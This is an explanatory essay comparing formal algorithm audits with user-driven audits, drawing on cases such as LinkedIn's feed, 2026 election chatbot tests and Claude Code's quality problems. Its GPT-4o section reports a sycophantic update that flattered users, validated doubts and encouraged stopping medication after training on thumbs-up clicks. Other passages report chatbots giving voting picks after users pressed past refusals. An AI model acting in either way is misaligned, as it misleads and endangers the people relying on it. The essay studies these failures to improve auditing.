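# Formal algorithm audits and user-driven audits: what each misses and how they can be combined

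## What are formal audits and user-driven audits?

An algorithm audit investigates whether a computer system's behaviour harms people, for example by misinforming them or discriminating against them. The system may be a search engine, a social media feed, a hiring tool or a chatbot. The auditor usually studies its outputs, because the company that runs it keeps the code and data private. Researchers, companies, journalists and regulators plan and run most of the audits in the academic literature. Other audits begin with users who notice something odd and start testing.

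A recent planned audit concerned the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. In October the Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots voters' questions and checked the answers. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

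The other example above arose spontaneously in 2025, when some women on LinkedIn suspected that its feed was showing their posts to fewer people than it should. Two of them, Gallop and Evans, arranged for two men to publish the same content at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet The Independent reported that the men's posts had much higher reach. Other women then switched their profiles to male and watched their numbers, in an experiment called #WearthePants, according to *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025). LinkedIn replied that its systems do not use age, race or gender to determine the visibility of posts, according to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*.

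The chatbot test is a formal audit, a planned test of a system in which an organising party chooses the question, the method and the sample. The LinkedIn episode is a user-driven audit, an investigation that people who use a system or are affected by it start and direct themselves. Who directs an audit doesn't determine how rigorous it is. Gallop and Evans built a comparison into their test, and a formal audit can be badly designed. User-engaged audits fall on a range between the two types. Experts or a company organise them, and users do part of the finding or judging.

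Some researchers use "audit" only for repeated, deliberate querying of a system. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any attempt, formal or informal, to test whether a system operates in a socially harmful way. This broader definition includes a user posting one screenshot and asking whether others see the same thing.

### Five designs for a formal audit

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) took the term "audit" from the audit study in social science, a field experiment that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In employment audits, researchers send real employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in the replies points to the name as the cause.

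The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, without focusing on any one of them. An algorithm audit, such as one of a search engine, instead examines a single company, which makes it more like investigative reporting and gives the company a reason to resist. Sandvig and colleagues describe five audit designs, which differ mainly in the auditor's position relative to the platform and its users.

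In a code audit, the auditor obtains the algorithm itself and can read its rules. Reading them is seldom enough to tell whether the system discriminates, because a discriminatory system is unlikely to contain a line of code that tests for race, and its behaviour depends on the data as much as on the code. In 2014, part of the ranking code of the discussion site Reddit was public, but expert programmers disagreed about what that part did.

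In a noninvasive user audit, the auditor surveys people about their normal use of a system, or collects their searches and results with their consent. This lets the auditor observe what real people receive. But because the auditor changes nothing, it is hard to tell what caused any difference between groups. The audit may also miss harms to groups with too few members in the sample, and surveys rely on people's memories of what they did online, which are unreliable.

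A scraping audit uses a script to send repeated queries to a platform and record the outputs. It can collect outputs in bulk, though mostly public ones. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix. The design again lacks random assignment, so it is better at showing what a system does than why. The chatbot test of 2026 is closest to this design, but it also involved judging the accuracy of each answer.

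In a sock puppet audit, the auditor writes programs that pose as users. The auditor can make two accounts identical except for one trait and see whether that trait changes how the platform treats them. Auditors can also test traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. However, the auditor has to deceive the platform by feeding it false data. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues also thought that both scraping and sock puppets were likely to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law on unauthorised access to computers.

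A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with people. The auditor recruits testers, typically through a marketplace for small paid tasks such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The testers run assigned searches and send back the results, so the auditor can see what the platform shows to human users in many places. Sandvig and colleagues judged this the most promising of the five, partly because human testers were unlikely to break the rules against automated access.

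They also imagined a collaborative audit with volunteers. Their closest example had no researcher in charge. Customers of Priceline, a travel site where buyers name their own price, pooled their bids and the outcomes on a separate website, BiddingForTravel. Some came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

Audits of generative AI mostly adapt these designs. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) describes how researchers typically simulate a use of the model with written prompts, signal a demographic group through a name or a dialect, and measure how the outputs differ. The model usually has no memory of earlier conversations during these tests.

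### First-, second- and third-party audits

The same design can produce very different audits depending on the auditor's relation to the operator. Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, use the standard three labels for this relation. In a first-party audit, the operator's own staff examine the system. They have the best access to it and are well placed to get a problem fixed, but the public rarely learns the results. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm is an exception. The review found discrimination against women, Amazon dropped the tool, and news of the review came out in 2018.

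In this usage, second-party audits are done by contractors. For instance, Wilson and Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so other researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit". General auditing practice also uses "second-party" for a check by a customer, such as an employer examining screening software it has bought. The two senses are easy to confuse, and readers can learn little from a claim that a system has passed a second-party audit unless they know who paid for the audit and what the auditors could examine.

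Third-party auditors have no contract with the operator. For example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that access and the motive to look for harm are inversely related across the three. Operators have the most access and the weakest motive, while independent auditors have the least access and the strongest motive. The argument is schematic, and Hacohen does not measure access or motive, but it fits the cases above.

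Users who investigate a platform independently are third parties too. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) therefore separate whether an audit is run by experts or users from whether it is first-, second- or third-party. They class the user-driven audit as a new kind of third-party audit. It is far less structured than an expert audit, and its many participants may not share a consistent goal.

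### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the ways users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" through day-to-day interaction with a system. Their definition is broad enough to include just noticing a problem and bringing it to others' attention. A user-driven audit, as defined above, is everyday auditing that grows into an investigation.

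They based the concept on 15 cases, which they found from their own knowledge and by searching news and social media. The cases are good evidence that users can find serious problems, but because this method favours cases that attracted attention, they are poor evidence of how often users succeed. The cases vary along three dimensions.

Algorithmic expertise is the participants' technical knowledge, which can be high or low. Joy Buolamwini was already a researcher when facial analysis software failed to detect her face unless she wore a white mask, and she later tested commercial products formally. Small business owners had little technical knowledge when they suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that did not buy advertising.

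Collectiveness is how much people work together, not how many take part. The Yelp owners compared theories on the site's forums. Many users of Booking.com, a hotel site, tested its rating system after noticing that scores looked too high, but they worked largely separately because the site gave them almost no way to talk to one another.

Organicness is the degree to which an audit starts and proceeds without outside direction. Twitter users ran almost all of the 2020 investigation of the site's photo-cropping algorithm themselves. ImageNet Roulette, by contrast, began with a tool that artists and researchers built to show the public how a model trained on a well-known image collection labelled their pictures. The audit became more organic as users chose their own images and discussed the results on social media.

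By these measures, the LinkedIn episode was organic and fairly collective. Most participants knew the platform well as users, regardless of how much they knew about ranking algorithms.

### Paid crowds and user-engaged audits

A crowdsourced audit is still a formal audit, even if it involves hundreds of people at their own computers. Shen and colleagues give several reasons. An outside party breaks the work into small tasks and decides what each worker does. The workers usually have no contact with one another and may not know what the researchers are looking for, and the researchers turn their results into a finding. The workers also do these tasks outside their ordinary use of the system. A worker who runs an assigned search for hotel prices has no trip to plan and no past experience of the site to compare with the result, and may not belong to the group that the system harms. Recruiting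 real people lets the organiser observe the system through their accounts, but those people don't control the question being studied.

Researchers disagree about whether paid crowdwork can count as a user-driven audit. Li and colleagues include audits in which a company hires a crowd to test its system. Hacohen takes a stricter view and classes paid crowdwork as "user-assisted" auditing, separate from audits that users initiate and govern. The stricter view is more useful because control matters more than payment. If a company pays people but lets them decide what to look for, the audit falls midway between formal and user-driven.

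The middle ground between formal and user-driven audits has grown quickly. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe a spectrum from practitioner-led work, in which the organiser guides and constrains what users test, to user-led work, in which users take the initiative. Their examples include Twitter's 2021 "bias bounty", a competition to find harmful biases in its cropping algorithm, and Google's AI Test Kitchen, a web application where people could try experimental chatbots and report problems.

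By 2026 the term also covered work on generative AI. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) contrasts expert red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, with user-engaged audits that recruit everyday users for their experience of real-world use.

### Instance-based and comparison-based evidence

Audits also differ in how much evidence they need to support a complaint. Shen and colleagues call evidence instance-based when a single output is enough to show a problem, because the system should never produce that output. When Google Photos labelled a Black programmer's friends "gorillas", one labelled photograph was enough, whatever the app's overall error rate. Comparison-based evidence shows a problem only when many cases or groups are compared. Latanya Sweeney saw an arrest-record advertisement next to a search for her name, but she had to search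 many names and compare the results statistically to show that such advertisements appeared more often with names associated with Black people.

One audit can find both individual faults and error rates. In the election test, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is a fault even as a single answer. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten, but finding those rates required asking both chatbots the same questions and counting the faulty answers.

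The LinkedIn complaint depends on comparison, since low reach for one post proves nothing. The comparison also has to isolate the cause of any difference. The Independent reported that Megan Cornish, a communications strategist, saw her post views rise by 399% after a week with her profile set to male. But she had also used ChatGPT to rewrite the profile in a different style, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from gender and how much from wording.

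Users can produce instance-based evidence with a screenshot. An organiser's control of the sample helps most with comparison-based evidence, though it gives the organiser no power over the system. Outside auditors and users can publish, complain or sue, but the operator decides whether to change anything unless a regulator or court can compel it to.

| | Formal audit | User-engaged audit | User-driven audit |
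|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | The organising party | The organiser sets the scope; users choose some of what to test | Users, who may change it as they go |
| Who is in the sample? | People, accounts or prompts that the organiser selects | Users whom the organiser recruits, or who answer an open call | Whoever noticed the problem or joined in |
| What evidence results? | Mainly comparisons and rates, for the chosen sample | Users' reports and judgements, often in a format the organiser sets | Mainly single outputs and informal comparisons |
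| What access does the auditor have? | From full code and data (first-party) to outputs alone (many third-party audits) | The product or a test version, occasionally the code | Users' own accounts and what they see there |
| Who can order a fix? | The operator, or a regulator or court with the power to compel it | The same; a company that runs the audit can act on it directly | The same; users can only press for one |

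## Why do formal audits miss problems that appear in use?

The organiser of a formal audit has to decide beforehand what to test for, which version to test and how many times to run the test, and each decision leaves something out. Users far outnumber testers, and they bring their own purposes and backgrounds to the finished product. No tester could have found some of the faults that users find first, but testers could have found many of the others.

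### Harms that auditors do not imagine or recognise

An audit can only measure harms that somebody thought to look for. In an early example from 2019, Holstein and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system. After release, the team learned of many other problems, such as the system labelling mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches". Shen and colleagues, who retell the case, add that users' complaints often surprised teams that had audited their systems thoroughly. Captioning systems have improved a great deal since then, but testing them for gender and racial bias still doesn't measure how well they handle religion.

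Adding mosques to the test images might not have been enough, because someone also has to notice that the caption is wrong and recognize that the error matters. Shen and colleagues argue that auditors may lack the cultural background or experience to do this.

Other harms are visible only to someone who knows the situation. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, discuss Reddit threads about severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have fed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had gone on for weeks. As an example report, they imagine someone writing that the model has spent two weeks telling their partner that the partner is a "chosen one". A tester who read one of those replies could easily take it for role-play, but the person living with the user knows that it isn't.

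### Unplanned uses and changes after the test

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Users talked to it in ways its developers had not foreseen, and in less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic posts, so Microsoft shut it down. Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping algorithm before release, but it failed to find the algorithm's bias. Shen and colleagues also blame this failure on unexpected use.

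Even a test that matches real use perfectly will go out of date as use changes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, reported that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a recent week. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A fault in Claude's voting answers could therefore have affected about ten times as large a share of conversations that day, even if the model had not changed. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests, so a test built around Senate races would under-represent those requests.

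The correct answers to voters' questions can also change after an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places differ by state, county and precinct and change with every election cycle. An answer that passed a test in one election could therefore be wrong in the next.

Companies keep changing their products while audits are under way. On 15 October, Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would gain state-specific voting details from the organisation Democracy Works. The Dewey Square Group was collecting Claude's answers that month for its study of voting questions, so the error rate it found may not apply to the version of Claude that people used on Election Day.

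### When the tested version is not the product

That study is the test of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes how it worked. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions concerned every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships, as well as the voting rules. To ask what voters really ask, the researchers copied the exact wording of Google's top autocomplete searches. (People may phrase things differently to a chatbot than to a search box, so this is only an approximation.)

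Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. On voting questions, one in four of Copilot's answers was wrong or out of date, a somewhat lower share than Claude's.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own software. Its spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that some of Claude's safeguards might therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable, as McQue reported.

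Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. On a chatbot's website, the company adds standing instructions, search tools, filters and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations to the model. A developer who uses the API supplies much of this or goes without. For example, Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and those instructions don't automatically apply to the API. However, Aciman said only that safeguards *may* have been inactive, which doesn't show that they would have corrected a wrong deadline. IFPG's comparison addresses the objection more directly, but it was an internal check by the party whose results were in dispute. Comparing website and API answers to the same questions, collected on the same dates and open to inspection, would settle most of the dispute.

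In 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developers' interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Writing in the Las Vegas Sun, the organisers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the models' websites. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesman for Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror a typical person's experience. Calling them meaningless goes too far, because developers build products on these interfaces and errors can reach the public through those products too.

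Testing through the website solves only part of the problem, because users of the same website can get different answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which explains the company's chatbot audits, lists subscription tier, location, language and conversation history among the things that can affect an answer. When IFPG asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

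NPR reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry" and pressed further, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that a test which deliberately seeks a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection would matter if NPR had claimed to measure how often chatbots give such lists, but it is much weaker against the narrower finding that a voter can get past the refusal with two or three prompts.

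### Rare failures and small samples

Aciman also said that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such request. Auditors who sample ordinary use are unlikely to see a failure that is even rarer.

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and an auditor runs 10,000 independent tests that resemble real conversations. Each test has a 99.999% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The auditor therefore has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

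If people have 10 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the same failure occurs about 100 times daily. If 1 in 1,000 of the people affected reports it, the company receives one report every ten days on average. The table repeats the calculation, changing only the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tests | Failures per day in 10 million conversations | Reports, if 1 in 1,000 affected people reports |
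|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 every 100 days |

Finding no failures in an audit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures a day. An auditor would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 failure at least once. The 151,872 answers in the voting study, if spread evenly, come to about 21,700 per chatbot, which gives roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing such a failure in any one chatbot.

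Users do better under these assumptions, but slowly, with about a 95% chance of at least one report within 30 days. Someone at the company still has to notice that report among the others and take it seriously, and the reporting rate will vary with the problem and the person.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the failure appears only in a three-week conversation, no number of single-prompt tests will find it. But an auditor who knows where to look can do far better than random sampling. Suppose the 1-in-100,000 failure happens only when people ask about one unusual subject, which comes up in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the chatbot fails in a tenth of those. Fifty tests on that subject would have a 99.5% chance of finding the failure. So an audit may miss a rare failure partly because nobody thought to test the situation in which it is common.

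### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This is the best-known failure of pre-release testing at OpenAI, and sample size can't explain it, because the fault was common and easy to see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

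The first checks OpenAI listed were its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

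OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide or health. OpenAI mentions no warning from these evaluations. It also tests models for hallucination and deception, but at the time it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Models that might be at the frontier undergo further tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red teams attack them. OpenAI doesn't say whether this update went through this further testing, which is meant to find quite different problems.

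Staff with long experience of the models also talked to the new version, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

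OpenAI had good numbers, but its testers were uneasy. It relied on the numbers and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew the model was not working as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

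User feedback helped cause the fault. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

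The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks used to train the model. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them and then score well on a test that counts clicks.

Users' complaints showed what was wrong with the model's replies, while the clicks recorded only whether someone liked or disliked them. Dai and colleagues recount that people posted examples of the model encouraging someone to stop taking medication or agreeing with conspiracy theories. When a post included a screenshot, other people could try the same prompt. Dai and colleagues call this feedback essential to OpenAI's discovery of the problem. OpenAI says it was also watching early usage and internal signals, so it is hard to know how much longer the update would have lasted without the public posts. In *Sycophancy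 in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

OpenAI promised a long list of changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing.
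- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- Users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

The company did deliver the choice of personalities, but this led to another fault that the evaluations missed. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to rewards used in training a "Nerdy" personality. No sharp drop in an evaluation score had revealed the problem. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company and some users noticed a bigger rise after the release of GPT-5.4. An investigation then found the first link to the cause. The fault was mostly harmless, but it suggests that OpenAI's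 tests could still miss a gradual change in behaviour a year after the sycophancy episode.

OpenAI's promises about launch decisions are much harder to verify. Outsiders can read published test scores or fuller release notes, but they can't tell from these whether a tester's unease would now stop an update that users seem to like.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which Claude writes and edits software, also noticed problems before the company's own checks caught them. For about six weeks in spring 2026, programmers complained that the tool had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

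On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, The Decoder reported, but users quickly said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. An update released on 26 March was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between its uses of other tools. The instruction measurably reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later, according to LeadDev.

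InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints described very different symptoms. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said the company's response left them feeling "gaslit". Anthropic had a similar problem in August 2025, when three infrastructure bugs were degrading Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company opened an investigation only when reports became more frequent and persisted.

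None of the 2026 changes affected the API, so an outside auditor who tested Claude through it during those six weeks would have found nothing wrong, however large the sample. Testing through the API would have made Claude look better than it was in Claude Code, whereas in the voting study Anthropic was concerned that the API could make Claude look worse than the product.

### How much of this is inherent?

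Shen and colleagues argue that some real-world conditions may be infeasible to predict and simulate in an artificial setting. This is clearly true of conditions that don't exist yet. No test in 2024 could check a chatbot's answer about a deadline that a state had not yet set, and no test of one update can cover its interaction with changes that engineers haven't written. Crowd behavior is also very hard to predict once users of a new product start copying one another, although a team of hostile testers would probably have found at least some of Tay's weaknesses.

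Most of the cases above are less excusable. A captioning test that included people of several religions would very likely have found the "churches" error. The Claude Code bug appeared when a user left a session idle for over an hour, resumed it and kept working. Anthropic had predicted in October that election questions would increase before the vote. A formal audit found the Spanish gap as soon as the organisers asked the questions in Spanish.

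The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of an avoidable miss. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. A direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem. Heeding the testers might also have been enough, but this is less certain, because they hadn't identified the problem and OpenAI would have had to delay an apparently popular update on a vague feeling. Whether companies should generally delay updates when testers feel uneasy depends on how often such updates turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that figure.

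OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that reports of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone outside OpenAI who followed the forum could have seen this shift in near real time, though the posts don't measure how common such use was among all users.

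In hindsight, it is easy to name the test that would have found a fault, but before release the team has to choose from more possible tests than it can run. Better testing could have prevented most of these particular failures, but not every failure of the same kind. Very rare ones would still be missed unless someone guessed the situation in which they occur.

Releasing a product to a few real users first is sensible, but it works only if the organiser collects the right information from them. In OpenAI's A/B test, real people used the new model for their own purposes, but the company mainly measured their clicks and usage, and this data wasn't detailed enough to reveal the sycophancy.

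## How do users investigate a system, and where does their evidence fall short?

Users who investigate a fault describe it, look for more examples and argue about its cause. But they can rarely tell how common the fault is, and the attention a complaint attracts is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

### The four phases of an everyday audit

Shen and colleagues divide everyday audits into four phases, based on a close comparison of four of their 15 cases. The first is initiation, when one or more people notice something wrong, usually by accident. For example, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. People notice more when they are already thinking about similar faults. The man who first saw the problem with Twitter's image cropping was posting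 about a similar fault in Zoom at the time.

In the awareness-raising phase, the people who noticed the fault tell others. A small group often does most of the investigating while a much larger one supports it. When YouTube creators suspected the site of cutting off advertising revenue to LGBTQ+ videos, some collected keywords, and many others helped with tagging or criticised the company on Twitter.

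Hypothesising and testing comes next. Other users of Google Translate entered their own sentences and found the same error for several more nationalities. At this stage people rely on "folk theories", their informal ideas about how a system works. Even a wrong folk theory can suggest a useful test.

Remediation covers all attempts to reduce the harm, including press coverage, lawsuits and changes by the company. Users sometimes try to fix the problem themselves. Some TikTok users believed that its algorithm was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, so they commented on those videos to push them up the rankings. A company's fix may not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translations, but users found them again in other languages in 2021.

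Audits can skip phases, go back to earlier ones or stop at any point. The model describes how audits unfold but can't predict which will succeed.

According to Shen and colleagues, users have lived experience of the harms and know the setting in which the output will be read. A Persian speaker, for example, can recognise without a researcher's help why it is wrong to congratulate someone who is bereaved. Users can also reason together, and because they choose what to investigate, they can drop a theory for a better one without asking an organiser.

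### What people find when asked to look

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, observed 23 people looking for harmful behaviour in online systems. Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. They started with five searches that the researchers expected to show bias (a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding), then made up their own. Over the next 14 days, they kept a diary of possible problems, with a screenshot and an explanation for each. Finally, in four workshops, groups of three to five each chose one diary entry and wrote a joint report on it.

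Participants usually spotted the biases the researchers expected, and some the researchers had not anticipated, such as the lack of disabled people in the wedding pictures. Twenty-two of them submitted 160 diary reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching.

Users' ideas about what to search for and what to look for in the results often came from their own lives. A participant who described herself as plus-size looked at body size in pictures of groups, and she searched for "gamer" because of conversations with her partner about video games. The page layout also helped, because Google Images shows many pictures in a grid, which makes patterns easier to see. One participant realised that the weddings pictured were nearly all Western only after noticing one that wasn't.

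Participants were less reliable at interpreting what they found. After searching for "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone, though Google may have shown them different pictures. When a minority group appeared in just one or two pictures, some participants took this as a sign of diversity and others as a sign of bias. Some expected a bias, searched for it and considered it confirmed on little or no evidence.

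Seven participants made the opposite mistake. They believed that search results should reflect reality and concluded that the results they saw probably did. One saw mostly women in the results and inferred that women dominated that field. People who learn about the world from a skewed system will find it hard to notice the skew.

The diary reports also needed sorting, because only 77 of the 160 both linked the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful. This partly reflects the instructions, which encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about. Group discussion helped identify information missing from the reports. One workshop discussed a report that YouTube's recommendations favoured male game developers. Participants asked about the user's age, gender, search history and advertising settings, all of which could have affected the recommendations.

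DeVos and colleagues paid the participants and told them to look for bias, and image search makes comparison unusually easy. The study is therefore better evidence of what biases people can find when asked than of how often they notice them unprompted. It also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many biases the participants overlooked.

### Most people post once

Li and colleagues studied much larger audits by analysing 17,984 tweets about four cases. Two, Twitter's cropping and ImageNet Roulette, are described above. The third was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs in the style of 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The fourth was the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed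 joint tax returns.

The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to label the rest.

| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising: suggests a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection: gives a result or a personal experience | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
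| Amplification: passes on news or brings in other people | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation: relates the case to wider issues | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Escalation: reacts, usually with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The classifier was about 88% accurate, so the smallest percentages are very rough. Even so, few tweets in any of the cases tried to explain the fault. The evidence figure for Portrait AI is also somewhat misleading, because many people were sharing their portraits with no intention of auditing the app.

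In each case, only 6% to 14% of participants tweeted more than once. The study's totals imply that people who tweeted once wrote about 84% of the cropping tweets and 61% of the Apple Card tweets. Many people shared the work, but attention was concentrated on a few. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts that drew the most likes and retweets had a median of about 123,000 followers, while other participants typically had around 100. The account that tweeted most often about the card was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news sites.

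Li and colleagues argue that short, emotional or repetitive tweets are valuable because they attract the press and put pressure on companies. This is plausible, since Portrait AI had the highest share of evidence but little press coverage, and its developer only added an apology and a promise to fix the problem soon. After ImageNet Roulette, by contrast, about 600,000 images were removed from the ImageNet collection. But the researchers deliberately chose cases that were already prominent, and the four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of publicity.

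Public pressure can also get a complaint investigated whether or not it is correct. New York's financial regulator announced an inquiry two days after Hansson's first post. About a year and a half later, it found no unlawful discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Some critics said the regulator's audit fell well below modern standards, so the finding is open to dispute, but the users' stories had not established discrimination either.

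### Yelp and Booking.com

The business owners who suspected Yelp consistently said that a Yelp salesperson had called to offer advertising, they had declined, and soon afterwards the site's filter had moved good reviews to a separate page, where reviews don't count towards the star rating.

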